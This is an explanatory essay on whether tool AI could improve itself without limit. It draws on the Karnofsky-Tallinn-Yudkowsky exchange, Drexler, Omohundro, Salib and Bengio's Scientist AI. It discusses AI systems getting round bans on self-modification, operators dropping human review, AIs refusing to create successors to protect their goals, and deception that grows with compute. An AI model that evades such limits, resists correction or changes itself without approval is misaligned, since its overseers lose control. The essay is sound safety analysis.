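# Can a tool AI improve itself without limit, and how likely is unlimited self-improvement in any AI?

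## What tool AI and recursive self-improvement are

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that computes an answer or a plan and presents it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. For example, a phone's route planner shows a way to the airport, and the driver decides whether to take it. Agent AI chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out itself. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes lasting improvements to itself or its successor, and each improvement makes the system better at producing further ones.

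Self-improvement in tool AI raises two separate questions. The first is whether a tool could take part in its own repeated improvement because that helps its operator, the person or organisation whose goals it serves. The second is whether any such process, in a tool or an agent, would run without limit. A tool might help to produce three better versions of itself and then no more, and an agent with full freedom to rewrite itself might stall at the same point. Whether a limit exists depends on how hard further improvement is and how much computing power and experiment it takes, regardless of who approves the changes. Waiting for human approval can slow the process but does not necessarily limit how far it can go.

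### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the prediction as a warning.

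Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is better at designing machines than they are. Unless M1 is already at the limit of what anyone can build, it should be able to design a better machine, M2, and M2 should be able to design M3. This reasoning doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. If each is half as large as the one before, the machines will keep improving forever but never pass a certain level. Good's argument therefore supports repeated improvement, but an intelligence explosion requires the further assumption that the improvements don't shrink too fast.

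Good also left open whether his machine was a tool or an agent. He described a machine that designs other machines but did not specify who would build them. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A machine that gives advice for people to act on would be a tool.

### Karnofsky's definition of a tool

The distinction between tools and agents took shape in a conversation about a charitable donation. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small research group that studied how to make a future general AI safe for humanity. On 10 May 2011 he telephoned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic,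 joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released an edited transcript of the call with the emails that followed, which ran until 24 June.

Karnofsky asked why a very capable AI should act at all. He argued that if a computer can calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its programmers can have it only report the result. His model was Google Maps, and on 18 May he wrote the program out in a few lines of pseudocode. It first turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. For each action on a fixed list, a prediction function then works out the likely outcome from a fixed body of data, and the utility function scores that outcome. The program reports the highest-scoring action, with displays that let the user examine what would follow at different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought that only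 the prediction function would have to exceed what people and computers could already do. Tallinn answered that the prediction function was the part that worried him, and later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it.

A year afterwards, on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky made the point publicly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique of the institute. His second objection, which a reader reposted on its own as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, contains the definitions that later writers have used. Both kinds of system begin in the same way:

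1. Calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, based on an existing data set D.

A tool then summarises this calculation for the user, explaining what A is, what A would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also give a high value of P. An agent instead executes A. All the intelligence can therefore be in the calculation, which both systems perform. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose which kind of system to build. Karnofsky believed that they could separate the two in most or all modern software. He also thought it a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" P to be high.

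Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, had read a draft and counted the tool argument among the complaints that he thought incorrect but that the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered it in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), and a good part of his reply concerned the summary. He pointed out that the full explanation of a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search tree of billions of possible sequences, which no user can read, so something has to select what the user sees. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong called the ability to summarise nearly the entire problem, because the best plan for a large goal may be a string of commands whose purpose no reader can see.

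This objection bears on the definition itself, because a program that picks its summary by predicting how the reader will respond is choosing an action for its effects. The tool has then become an agent whose only actions are words. In a comment under Yudkowsky's article, Karnofsky replied by imagining a tool version of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. The program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it, and answer questions about its effects, using fixed algorithms that no utility function drives. It would contain no procedure for carrying the policy out. Yudkowsky objected that users have no idea what AIXI's internal models represent, because the specification ties those models only to predictions of sensory data. This is a serious obstacle to getting a readable report from AIXI, but the definition still holds if a fixed procedure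 produces the report and the program does not search for words that will influence the reader.

### Two meanings of "tool AI"

Participants in the debate also disagreed, without quite noticing it, about whether a tool could change itself. Yudkowsky described his subject as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" and gave "Google Maps AGI" and "tool AI" as synonyms. (An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that answers questions; AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human or greater ability across domains.) By that definition, a tool AI cannot improve itself, because a system that did so would not count as a tool.

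Yudkowsky had some reason to read Karnofsky this way. In an email of 12 May 2011, Karnofsky had compared prediction with arithmetic. Computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight by running procedures that people already understood, faster and more reliably. He suggested that a superhuman predictor might be built the same way, without anyone having to let it rewrite its own source code. Yudkowsky thought it "unlikely, but not impossible" that anyone could build a smarter-than-human oracle without self-improvement.

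Karnofsky had claimed that a tool could do without self-modification, but he did not rule it out. In the 2012 objection he wrote that a tool "could be plugged into a self-improvement process", which he expected to end and produce a new tool. A commenter under the reposted objection described the simplest version, in which the tool outputs new code for itself and people decide whether to install it. Karnofsky had described something similar on 21 June 2011, when he predicted that development teams would ask an early AGI for ways to improve itself and consider its suggestions as a driver considers a suggested route.

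In an email of 26 May, Karnofsky sketched a different version, describing what the owner of such a system might do if he did try self-modification. The program would modify its prediction function and calculate a plan. If the plan was fast and certain enough, the program would display it; otherwise it would modify the prediction function again and repeat. No person inspects the individual modifications. The system is a tool in that it leaves the final plan to its owner, but it improves in an autonomous loop, in which AI systems propose, judge and adopt changes with little or no human decision. In a human-directed loop, people set the goal, judge the proposed changes and decide which to adopt. Calling a system "only a tool" describes what happens to its answers, so we still have to ask who approves changes to the system.

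Tallinn described another kind of system, an oracle that could improve itself but "refrains", perhaps because it lacks the drive or because some mechanism prevents it. He argued that reprogramming itself would "clearly occur to it as a possible action". Karnofsky answered that the program might suggest such an action but could not execute it. His pseudocode supports this narrow point. The list of possible actions can include "Replace the prediction function with version B". The program would score that action and report it if it ranked highest, but would have no inclination to carry it out that it needed to resist. Tallinn's worry still applies to a system whose prediction function is more than a plain calculation, and in 2011 neither man could say what a superhuman prediction function would look like inside.

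At the end of the exchange, Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's view as 99% confidence or more in a combined claim that the first AGI would be a planning oracle of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another class of AGI. Tallinn gave the combined claim less than 10%, and probably less than 1% after weighing further evidence. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his position, but was close enough for the moment. He attributed their disagreement more to philosophy and to intuitions about how people would use such a system than to computer science, and repeated this in the takeaways quoted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*. These figures are guesses, made before anyone had a system to test them on. Still, the last part of the claim depends on what operators choose to do, which no definition of a tool can settle.

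### Four kinds of change

"Self-improvement" often stands for several different things, and evidence for a weak one can pass for evidence of a strong one.

Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), memory or surrounding software, whether or not the change improves it. For example, an assistant modifies itself when it saves a note about a user's preferences, and it will do worse afterwards if it misunderstood the user.

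A system improves itself when it produces a lasting change that makes it better at its tasks. For example, a chess program can play thousands of games against copies of itself with different settings and keep the settings that win most often. This makes it better at chess but not at choosing settings, because the procedure for testing them has not changed. The improvement therefore does not help the program make further improvements.

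In recursive self-improvement, each improvement to an AI system helps produce further improvements. A language model might rewrite part of the code that trains its successor, so that the successor is a better programmer and improves the training code further. For this to happen, the system must get better at a task that includes, or at least helps with, improving the system. Programming and AI research meet that condition, but chess does not.

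Unlimited self-improvement is recursive self-improvement with no ceiling on capability. No example exists. The closest is Good's hypothetical series of machines, assuming that each machine can design a better one and that the gains do not dwindle away. A program may repeat the improvement process forever and still only approach a fixed level of capability. Unlimited improvement also does not require capability to become infinite in finite time. If capability doubled every year, it would eventually pass every level but remain finite at every date.

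Self-modification, self-improvement, recursive self-improvement and unlimited self-improvement are successively stronger claims, and each requires more evidence than the last. A log of a system's edits to itself is enough to show self-modification. Showing self-improvement requires comparing the system's performance before and after the edits, and for recursive self-improvement the comparison must include its ability to make improvements. No finite record can prove that improvement is unlimited, because progress could always stop soon after the latest result. Arguments for or against unlimited improvement must therefore rely on theory and the trend of the gains.

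### What the "self" is

All four definitions describe a system that changes itself, but in practice it is often unclear where the system ends. Most narrowly, the system is a single running program. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show what this leaves out. Computer scientists needed about fifteen years to prove that some positions require at least twenty moves, and about fifteen more to write a program that solves any position in twenty or fewer. No human brain can do this unaided, but people wrote a program that could, without changing their brains. An AI might likewise write a program far better than itself at some task without altering its own code. If only changes to the original program count, this is not self-improvement, even though the AI has created a new capability.

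Tallinn noted that an AGI programming another AGI might be enough for an intelligence explosion. The machines in Good's argument also design other machines. This is a reason to define the "self" in self-improvement as a model together with its successors. That definition also fits present-day AI, where a laboratory usually replaces a model with a newly trained version and does not expect it to rewrite its own weights.

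A wider definition of the "self" includes the whole laboratory, with its researchers, computers, data and software. Tallinn leaned towards this definition when he proposed using early versions of an AGI as tools in its own development, as programmers use compilers to compile compilers. Karnofsky objected that this was a different subject. He wrote that Tallinn was describing people who work in tandem with computers, not a computer that modifies its source code "all on its own" until it becomes smarter than human beings. Both descriptions were accurate. If the self is the laboratory, recursive improvement has been routine for decades, because engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but it has little in common with what Good had in mind.

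One way to keep the wide view from counting all AI progress as self-improvement is to compare what the same researchers, with the same computers and budget, can do with the old model and with the new one. If the new model lets them produce the next improvement sooner, or produce one they couldn't produce before, then the AI has contributed to its own improvement, and the size of the difference measures how much. If nothing changes, the laboratory is improving the AI without the AI's help.

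### Four cases

A program can help improve itself without the improvement being recursive. A compiler, for example, translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and many compilers can translate their own source code. When programmers add a technique for producing faster programs, they first compile the new source with the old compiler. The resulting compiler applies the technique to the programs it translates, but is itself slow because the old compiler built it. Compiling the source again with this new compiler produces one that also runs faster. A third pass normally produces the same program again. The compiler has helped make a lasting improvement to itself, but the gain stops after one round because the idea came from the programmers. Shorter waiting times may help them work on the next version, which makes the team's work as a whole weakly recursive.

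The route planner is the simplest tool of the four, and it does not improve itself. It compares routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. Handling requests does not change its algorithm. Engineers may use records of those requests to improve it, but better directions do not help them write better software. The planner cannot contribute to its own improvement in that way because it only answers questions about routes. A general planner with the same two-step design could answer "which change to this program would make its predictions more accurate?" as readily as a question about roads. Tallinn raised this possibility with Karnofsky, who answered "Maybe" and doubted that even a very capable system could find changes that it knew to be improvements in every domain.

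A coding assistant that writes training code for its successor is the clearest example of a tool inside a recursive process. An engineer asks for a faster way to prepare data or a better training routine. The assistant returns code, the engineer tests it and decides whether to use it, and the laboratory trains a new model. The old assistant's weights never change, so on the single-program view it has not modified itself. If successors count, this is self-improvement, and it is recursive if the new model writes better training code than the old one did. The loop is human-directed because people choose the goal and adopt the changes. If the laboratory let the assistant start training runs and adopt the best model without asking, the assistant would be acting as an agent in an autonomous loop, even if it wrote exactly the same code.

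The last case is an agent that edits its own harness, the software around a model that turns it into a working system. The harness includes the agent's prompts, tools, memory and the code that controls them. For example, an agent might keep failing at long jobs because it loses track of earlier steps. It writes itself a routine for keeping notes, runs a set of test jobs and keeps the routine because more of them succeed. This is self-modification in the strictest sense, since the running system changes its own parts. It is self-improvement only if the evaluator, the test that decides what counts as better, measures something real. It is recursive if the change helps the agent revise its harness again. Better notes may well help, because that revision is a long programming job, but a change that only makes the agent better at booking flights does not. If the agent instead submits the same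 edit to an engineer for approval, it is a tool as far as its own improvement is concerned.

### Drexler's distributed picture

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that it is a mistake to look for a single AI that improves itself. He described a future of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. A translation system, for example, takes in text and produces text, and it can draw on enormous knowledge of the world without having goals of its own. Developing a new service is also a bounded task, made up of smaller tasks such as interpreting what people ask for, suggesting designs, building and testing them, and monitoring the results. As AI takes over more of these tasks, AI research speeds up and produces better systems for doing them. Drexler calls this recursive improvement "systemic, not internal to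 distinct systems or agents".

Drexler separates the development of AI from its use. A translation system, for example, doesn't need the ability to develop AI. A separate development system, with far more data and computing power, produces the translator and later its replacement, and people can test each version before they release it. Stable systems build other stable systems, and none has to rewrite itself while it runs. Drexler called this process "asymptotically" recursive because it has no distinct starting point and becomes recursive gradually, as the share of research tasks done by machines approaches 100%.

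In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argued that this process had already begun, and gave examples. Researchers once derived the gradients used to train neural networks by hand for each family of models. Software such as Theano automated that work and opened the field to many more people. Newer methods for choosing a model's settings are often at least ten times as efficient as trying every combination on a grid. Other programs search for network designs or write low-level code for graphics chips. In his view, relaxing any one bottleneck brings a modest gain, but removing all of them would be revolutionary.

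The examples make a good case that improvement in AI has many sources and that no single program contains the loop. They are weaker evidence of AI improving AI. Software that computes gradients, for example, is ordinary mathematics in code and belongs in the same category as a compiler. Drexler's stronger claim, that self-transforming agents would add nothing of value that services could not supply, is a forecast about what developers will find useful, and others in the field expect agents to win on speed and convenience. Drexler does not treat the outcome as automatic. He notes in the essay that some people expect the whole ecosystem to collapse into one opaque agent, and he relies on "strenuous, intelligent, and (in my view) probably adequate effort" to prevent this. Yudkowsky took the contrast between local and distributed explosions seriously and gave it a section in a long paper on the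 economics of an intelligence explosion.

Drexler did not claim that humans must direct his distributed process. In 2019 he expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". But he also distinguished basic research, which finds better algorithms and training methods, from the development of applications for use in the world. He held that applications need strong human guidance to make them do what people want, but that basic research could be fast, open-ended and recursive with relatively little guidance. On this view, a collection of tools that each take a request and return a result may still improve itself with almost no human decisions, if each result goes straight to the next tool without needing a person's approval.

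## The argument that a tool could improve itself without limit for its operator

A tool doesn't have to want to improve in order to improve repeatedly, because its operator can want it instead. Suppose a company sells weather forecasts to farmers, and its forecasting program is also good at writing software. The company asks the program for a more accurate version of itself, tests the result, puts it to work, and then makes the same request of the new version. The argument that this could go on without limit has five premises:

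1. The operator has a goal that a more capable tool would serve.
2. The tool can produce designs for a better version of itself.
3. The operator, or a procedure that the operator has approved, adopts those designs.
4. The new version is also a tool, and it is at least as good as the old one at producing designs.
5. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 sets a stopping point.

If steps 1 to 4 work for the first version, the company gets a second. If they work for the second, it gets a third. As long as they keep working, the company can reach the millionth version without ever turning the program into an agent. So being a tool does not in itself prevent endless improvement. The improvement could still end, because the steps might work for eleven versions and fail for the twelfth.

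As with Good's series of machines, the versions could keep improving forever and still have a ceiling. Suppose the program predicts the next day's rain correctly 70% of the time, and a perfect forecaster with the same measurements would be right only 90% of the time. If each new version closes half of the remaining gap, the second is right 80% of the time, the third 85% and the fourth 87.5%. Every version is better than the one before, but none reaches 90%. To show that there is no ceiling, the argument needs a further premise, that for any level of capability, some later version will exceed it. The five premises don't imply this.

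### Whose motive drives the process

The best-known argument that AI will improve itself rests on the AI's own goals. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to self-improvement. A system with goals could change its own software or hardware. Many such changes would damage it, but a good one would help it meet its goals over its entire future, so Omohundro expected these systems to work hard at finding good changes, and to study themselves if they lacked a good model of how they worked. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that whatever you want, you can probably achieve it better by making yourself smarter.

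Karnofsky objected that this reasoning assumes the AI is an agent. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* he pointed out that Omohundro defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. A route planner doesn't fit that definition, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to have a drive to improve itself.

The point about lasting benefits does apply to the operator, though, because an improvement to a tool helps each time someone uses it. Suppose a change takes engineers 1,000 hours and saves users one minute per question. The time saved matches the time spent after 60,000 questions. A popular service might receive that many in a day, while a family business that asks ten questions a week would need more than a century. An operator with enough users can therefore have as strong a reason to improve a tool as Omohundro's agent has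 to improve itself.

An operator's motive to improve a tool can go away more easily than an agent's motive to improve itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk published by Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro imagined a designer who makes an agent feel nauseous whenever it thinks about changing its source code. He expected the agent to treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do the modified computations or by adding a new layer on top of its own code and making its changes there. He thought it hopeless to try to keep such systems from improving themselves. A tool has no motive to get around such a ban. Its operator may have one, but an operator can also be satisfied with the present version, run out of money or decide that the next version is too risky.

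Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about how strong the operator's motive for self-improvement would be. In the emails they released, Tallinn suggested that self-improvement would be by far the easiest gain for anyone who had built a general planner and wasn't concerned with safety. Karnofsky answered "Probably not". He thought the operator would want medical advances or, if ruthless, superweapons quickly, and would first see whether the existing planner could deliver them, because a planner clever enough to improve its own general intelligence could probably do so already.

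Tallinn also argued that if several groups had such planners, competition would put each under great pressure to make its own the best predictor, to cut the time it spent waiting for people, and to sabotage the others. Karnofsky accepted this but doubted that it mattered much, because the first ruthless owner to switch on a planner would probably win, with or without self-modification. His answer depends on one group being far ahead. When several companies sell similar systems, as they now do with language models, a tool is good enough only if it compares well with its competitors, and that standard rises with every release. Tallinn's account of the operator's motive fits this situation better than Karnofsky's.

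### Why an agent might refuse to improve itself

Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the usual argument even for agents. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a more capable AI with different goals is a threat to whoever creates it, and that this holds for an AI creator as much as for a human one. An AI that understood this would have reason to leave itself as it is. (He writes of AIs having fears and reasons, but allows readers to take these words as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would behave.)

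Suppose that a paper clip-making AI, AI1, builds a more capable one, AI2, to do the same job. AI1 gives AI2 a copy of its own objective function, the rule that scored AI1's performance during training. If the rule rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, AI1 has created a stronger competitor for the world's steel. AI1 could avoid this by rewarding both systems based on a single shared score. Salib argues that AI2 might still end up with different goals, because training often produces a system that pursues something merely correlated with its reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

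He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and the world always had more chests than keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before it opened the last chest, although half were useless. In the same way, AI1 might have come to value bending metal into clips. If AI2 learns that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting, it would be wasting metal by AI1's standards.

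AI1 faces the same problem if it retrains itself instead of building a separate machine. The retrained system could have new goals, and as Salib pointed out in a reply to readers, it would then want to keep them.

According to Salib, whether an agent holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning its successors (making them share its goals). In three of the six possible orders, the agent learns to align its successors before it recognises the danger, so it improves itself as far as it can without pausing. Salib considers these orders unlikely because he expects easier problems to be solved before harder ones. Most people can understand the danger from a more capable AI, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects an agent to recognise the danger first, then become able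 to improve itself, and only much later learn to align its successors. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability as a result, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

The argument is weakest for improvements that leave an agent's goals alone, such as running the same program on faster chips. Salib grants that the risk here is low, though he suspects that a very large increase in speed could change what a system values. He adds that people would have a good chance of noticing an AI that started building a chip factory. But an agent wouldn't need to build one if it were inside a company that already buys faster chips every year. An agent might also find changes to its code that it could prove harmless to its goals, and it would have no reason to refuse them.

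None of this applies to a tool with no stake of its own, as Salib acknowledges in a footnote. People might build narrow systems with no awareness of their own situation and use them to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but leaves it outside his argument, which is about systems that act to achieve their own goals. The weather program loses nothing when the company replaces it. A more general tool might be able to explain the risk, as GPT-4 already could when Salib wrote, but that wouldn't give it a reason to withhold a design. If Salib is right, agents would tend not to improve themselves, while people kept using tools to improve AI.

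With a tool AI, the operator bears the risk of an upgrade. Like AI1, a company about to install a stronger version must judge whether it will still serve the company's purposes. Salib observes that people keep building more capable AI despite the danger, partly because each laboratory expects its rivals to continue. He thinks AIs might agree to stop more easily, for example by showing one another their code. Human operators can't do that, so fear of the successor probably restrains them less than it would restrain the AIs Salib describes.

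### Whether a tool can design a better tool

Karnofsky and Tallinn debated whether Karnofsky's planner could improve its own prediction function. On 13 May 2011, Tallinn reasoned that a planner unable to predict the effects of changes to its own code would not really be more powerful than its makers. He would not call its arrival a takeoff, the sudden leap in machine ability that worried him. He thought a planner that could predict those effects could find improvements, and the only remaining question was whether anything would implement them.

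Karnofsky thought that a planner might cure every disease and still be unable to improve its own predictions, because it would be hard to tell a better version from a worse one. A chess program can test thousands of changes in simulated games because programmers know the rules of chess completely. To test a general intelligence in the same way, he thought, they would need either a perfect simulation of the real world or a formal account of general intelligence, and anyone with such an account could build the superhuman planner directly.

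Karnofsky also thought that the first such planner would probably use the human method of prediction, running on better hardware. That method evolved through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and even a very clever computer could not repeat the process quickly. Tallinn replied that human thought is a recent product of evolution and so probably far from perfect. Brains evolved from unsuitable materials, under selection for the survival of genes, which is one reason people have so many cognitive biases. A mind with different strengths, such as the ability to follow extremely long chains of inference, would probably find easy improvements that people had missed. In the end Karnofsky thought there was a substantial probability that an AGI could improve its own prediction algorithm, and also a substantial probability that it could not, or not efficiently.

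His point about chess has held up well. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Outside games, though, developers have improved their systems without a perfect simulation or a theory of intelligence. They train a network on a large amount of data and measure how well it does on tasks it hasn't seen. Some current models also generate their own training data, set themselves harder problems and score their own answers. These methods don't prove that a new version is better at everything, but the weather company only needs better forecasts.

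The tool can propose fifty designs without knowing which is an improvement, and the company can test them all. If one in fifty works and each test takes a day, the company finds an improvement about every fifty days. Karnofsky asked for a change that the planner *knows* to be an improvement in every domain, but the argument needs much less than that. His point about trial and error is harder to answer. If the tests involve waiting for real weather, a more intelligent program can choose better tests but can't make the weather come sooner.

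### Who adopts the designs

A design has no effect until the operator installs it, either by hand or by approving a procedure that does so automatically. On 15 May 2011 Tallinn described a very simple procedure of this kind, a "master" program that queries the predictor for improvements to its code and installs them. He thought this made any powerful question-answering system unstable, because someone would only have to connect a trivial program to it, and the combination could start rewriting itself or changing the world irreversibly.

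Karnofsky agreed that adding such a program would probably be easy, but doubted that a sensible owner would do it. He wrote that the last thing he would want was to let the system modify itself beyond recognition and take its own actions in the world. Even if it could usefully rewrite itself, he might be afraid to let it. He would expect at least a week's lead over everyone else, long enough to get what he needed without any rewriting.

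This argument assumes a cautious owner with no close rivals. It also assumes that the owner must allow both self-modification and independent action, or neither. But the weather company could let a script install every new version that passes its tests and still send the forecasts only to farmers.

Operators can also give up control gradually. In his 2012 objection, Karnofsky suggested that a tool might begin by proposing what data to collect, with people reviewing each proposal. Once a step clearly worked as intended, they could let the tool do it without review. An operator could treat code changes the same way. A company that has approved two hundred small changes without finding a fault has some reason to stop reading them, but much less reason to assume the next change is equally safe if a far more capable version of the tool wrote it.

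### What would end the process

Karnofsky expected a tool's self-improvement process, though "quite powerful", to stop after a set number of iterations or at a set "intelligence threshold". He added that the idea of a self-improving algorithm sounds very powerful but had not led to many "explosions" in software by 2012.

The operator chooses the number of iterations. If the weather company sets it to ten, the process stops after ten rounds, but the company can start it again with the latest version as many times as it likes.

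A threshold stops the process only if a test can measure the tool's performance and the tool can reach the required score. Suppose the company tells the process to stop when forecasts are right 88% of the time. With the figures used earlier, the fourth version scores 87.5% and the fifth 88.75%, so the process stops at the fifth. If the company had asked for 95%, the process would never stop by itself, even though no version would pass 90%. The five premises allow exactly this combination of a process with no stopping point and a ceiling on what it produces.

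In the self-modifying planner that Karnofsky sketched in May 2011, the self-modification loop ends once the program has found a plan that is fast and certain enough for its operator. This stopping rule works for a goal that someone can achieve once, such as curing a particular disease, but not for one like "forecast the weather more accurately than our competitors", which a company has to achieve again every season. The loop might also end because no new design passes the tests, or because the operator can no longer pay for the tests.

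All of these limits depend on the operator's choices or on the difficulty of the problem. But whether the system is a tool also affects whether the process stops. An agent with the drive to self-improve that Omohundro described has a reason to remove a limit of ten rounds, because an eleventh would help it meet its goals. A tool has no such reason, so the limit should hold as long as each new version is still a tool. Karnofsky was right that an operator could run a powerful improvement process and have it stop, but he gave no reason to think that every operator would want it to stop.

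### How much human review slows the process

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first new version takes 8 weeks of machine time to design and train, and each later version takes half as long as the one before. Suppose also that people need 1 week to review each version before they adopt it.

| Versions adopted | Total time with review | Total time without review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 weeks | 8 weeks |
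| 2 | 14 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 17 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 5 | 20.5 weeks | 15.5 weeks |
| 10 | about 26 weeks | just under 16 weeks |
| 50 | about 66 weeks | just under 16 weeks |

The machine time for *n* versions adds up to 16 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) weeks, so without review, any number of versions fits within 16 weeks. Review adds one week per version. The machine takes less than three hours to produce the tenth version, so from then on review takes almost all the time, and the operator adopts about one version a week. Review slows the adoption of new versions enormously but doesn't limit their number. The operator adopts 36 versions in the first year and more than 500 in ten years.

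The column without review also shows why the halving shouldn't be taken literally. By the fortieth version, the machine would have about nine millionths of a second to design and train its successor. Long before that, some step that can't get any faster would limit how quickly new versions could appear, whether or not people were reviewing the results.

Review could take longer as the designs became more complicated. If each review took a week longer than the one before, ten versions would need 55 weeks of review and about 71 weeks in all. The process would keep slowing down but would still have no end. Human judgement limits the number of rounds only if the reviewers reject a design. For example, they might refuse to adopt any design they can't understand, and sooner or later a design might be beyond all of them. They could then stop, or they could ask the current version to explain the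 next one, but then they would be relying on the tool to judge its own successor.

Operators can also review less often. Drexler distinguishes human participation in AI research from guidance and monitoring, and holds that people can guide and monitor the work from outside the central research loop without slowing it down. In the illustration, a company that reviewed only every tenth version would have its first ten in about 17 weeks instead of 26. But nine versions would each have helped to design the next before anyone looked at them. Under the competition Tallinn described, a company could find it hard to give up the nine weeks saved.

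### Scientist AI

The current form of the tool proposal comes from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and make predictions about it without pursuing goals in it. The system's world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would work with probabilities, so each answer would come with a measure of its uncertainty. A user who doubted an answer could ask for the justification of each step, as scientists do when they review one another's work.

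Karnofsky had pictured his planner as a calculation that people wrote and understood. A Scientist AI would use neural networks, which learn from data, so it might become an agent without anyone intending it. The group proposes several precautions, including fixing the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the effects of the system's answers, and asking questions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. An election forecast, for example, can change how people vote, so a system might make its forecast come true by publishing it. In the imagined world nobody reads the forecast, so the system can only predict what would have happened anyway.

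Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses for a Scientist AI. It could help researchers in fields such as medicine. It could act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the risk was too high. It could also help people build even smarter AI, up to superintelligence, more safely than they could with agents, which the group considers particularly dangerous for this work. The researchers would set the goal, the system would supply explanations and designs for experiments, and people would decide what to build. The group argues that this research doesn't require an agent, because good predictions are enough for designing experiments. But users might also want help building an agent, and then the process would continue but the next version would not be a tool.

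The group expects a Scientist AI to become both safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. The group contrasts this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception when developers trained them with more computing power. If the group is right, safety concerns would give operators less reason to stop adding computing power. However, a system can approach a single best solution but not pass it. With a fixed objective and fixed data, a Scientist AI would be like the weather program that keeps improving and never reaches 90%. To get further, its operators would need new data, perhaps from experiments the system suggested, which somebody would have to carry out.

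## Whether a tool that keeps improving remains a tool

The argument for endless improvement assumes that every new version of a tool is also a tool. That could stop being true in two ways. The weather company might connect its program to farmers' irrigation systems so that it acts on its own forecasts, which would make it an agent. Or the company might keep selling only forecasts but let the improvement loop run autonomously. Competition gives operators a reason to make both changes, and some writers argue that a tool could turn into an agent even if its operator wanted to prevent it.

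### Competition from systems that act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that an AI limited to giving advice will lose to one that can act. His argument is partly economic, because people usually want a result and advice is only a step towards it. A driver who asks for directions, for example, would often rather have a car that drives itself.

Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the work. Branwen cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process which aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If human decisions take up half the time in a trading system, even an infinitely fast computer can at most double the system's speed.

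As the tool improves, the incentive to remove the human reviewer grows, because review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a program takes nine hours to do its part of a job and the reviewer takes one. Removing the reviewer cuts the job from ten hours to nine. If a later version of the program does its part in nine minutes, removing the reviewer cuts the job from 69 minutes to 9, which is almost eight times as fast.

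The reviewer may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the computer suggested moves and the person picked among them. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the openings in advance.

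Karnofsky had expected advanced AI to give advice because most software already worked that way. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky answered that people notice the software they interact with and overlook the rest. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without needing anyone's approval.

Drexler accepts that competition will push people to let AI make decisions that depend on speed, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. He doesn't expect the same for strategic decisions, where there is more time and mistakes are more serious. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose among them without losing much. A strategy that people have approved in advance can still include very fast responses.

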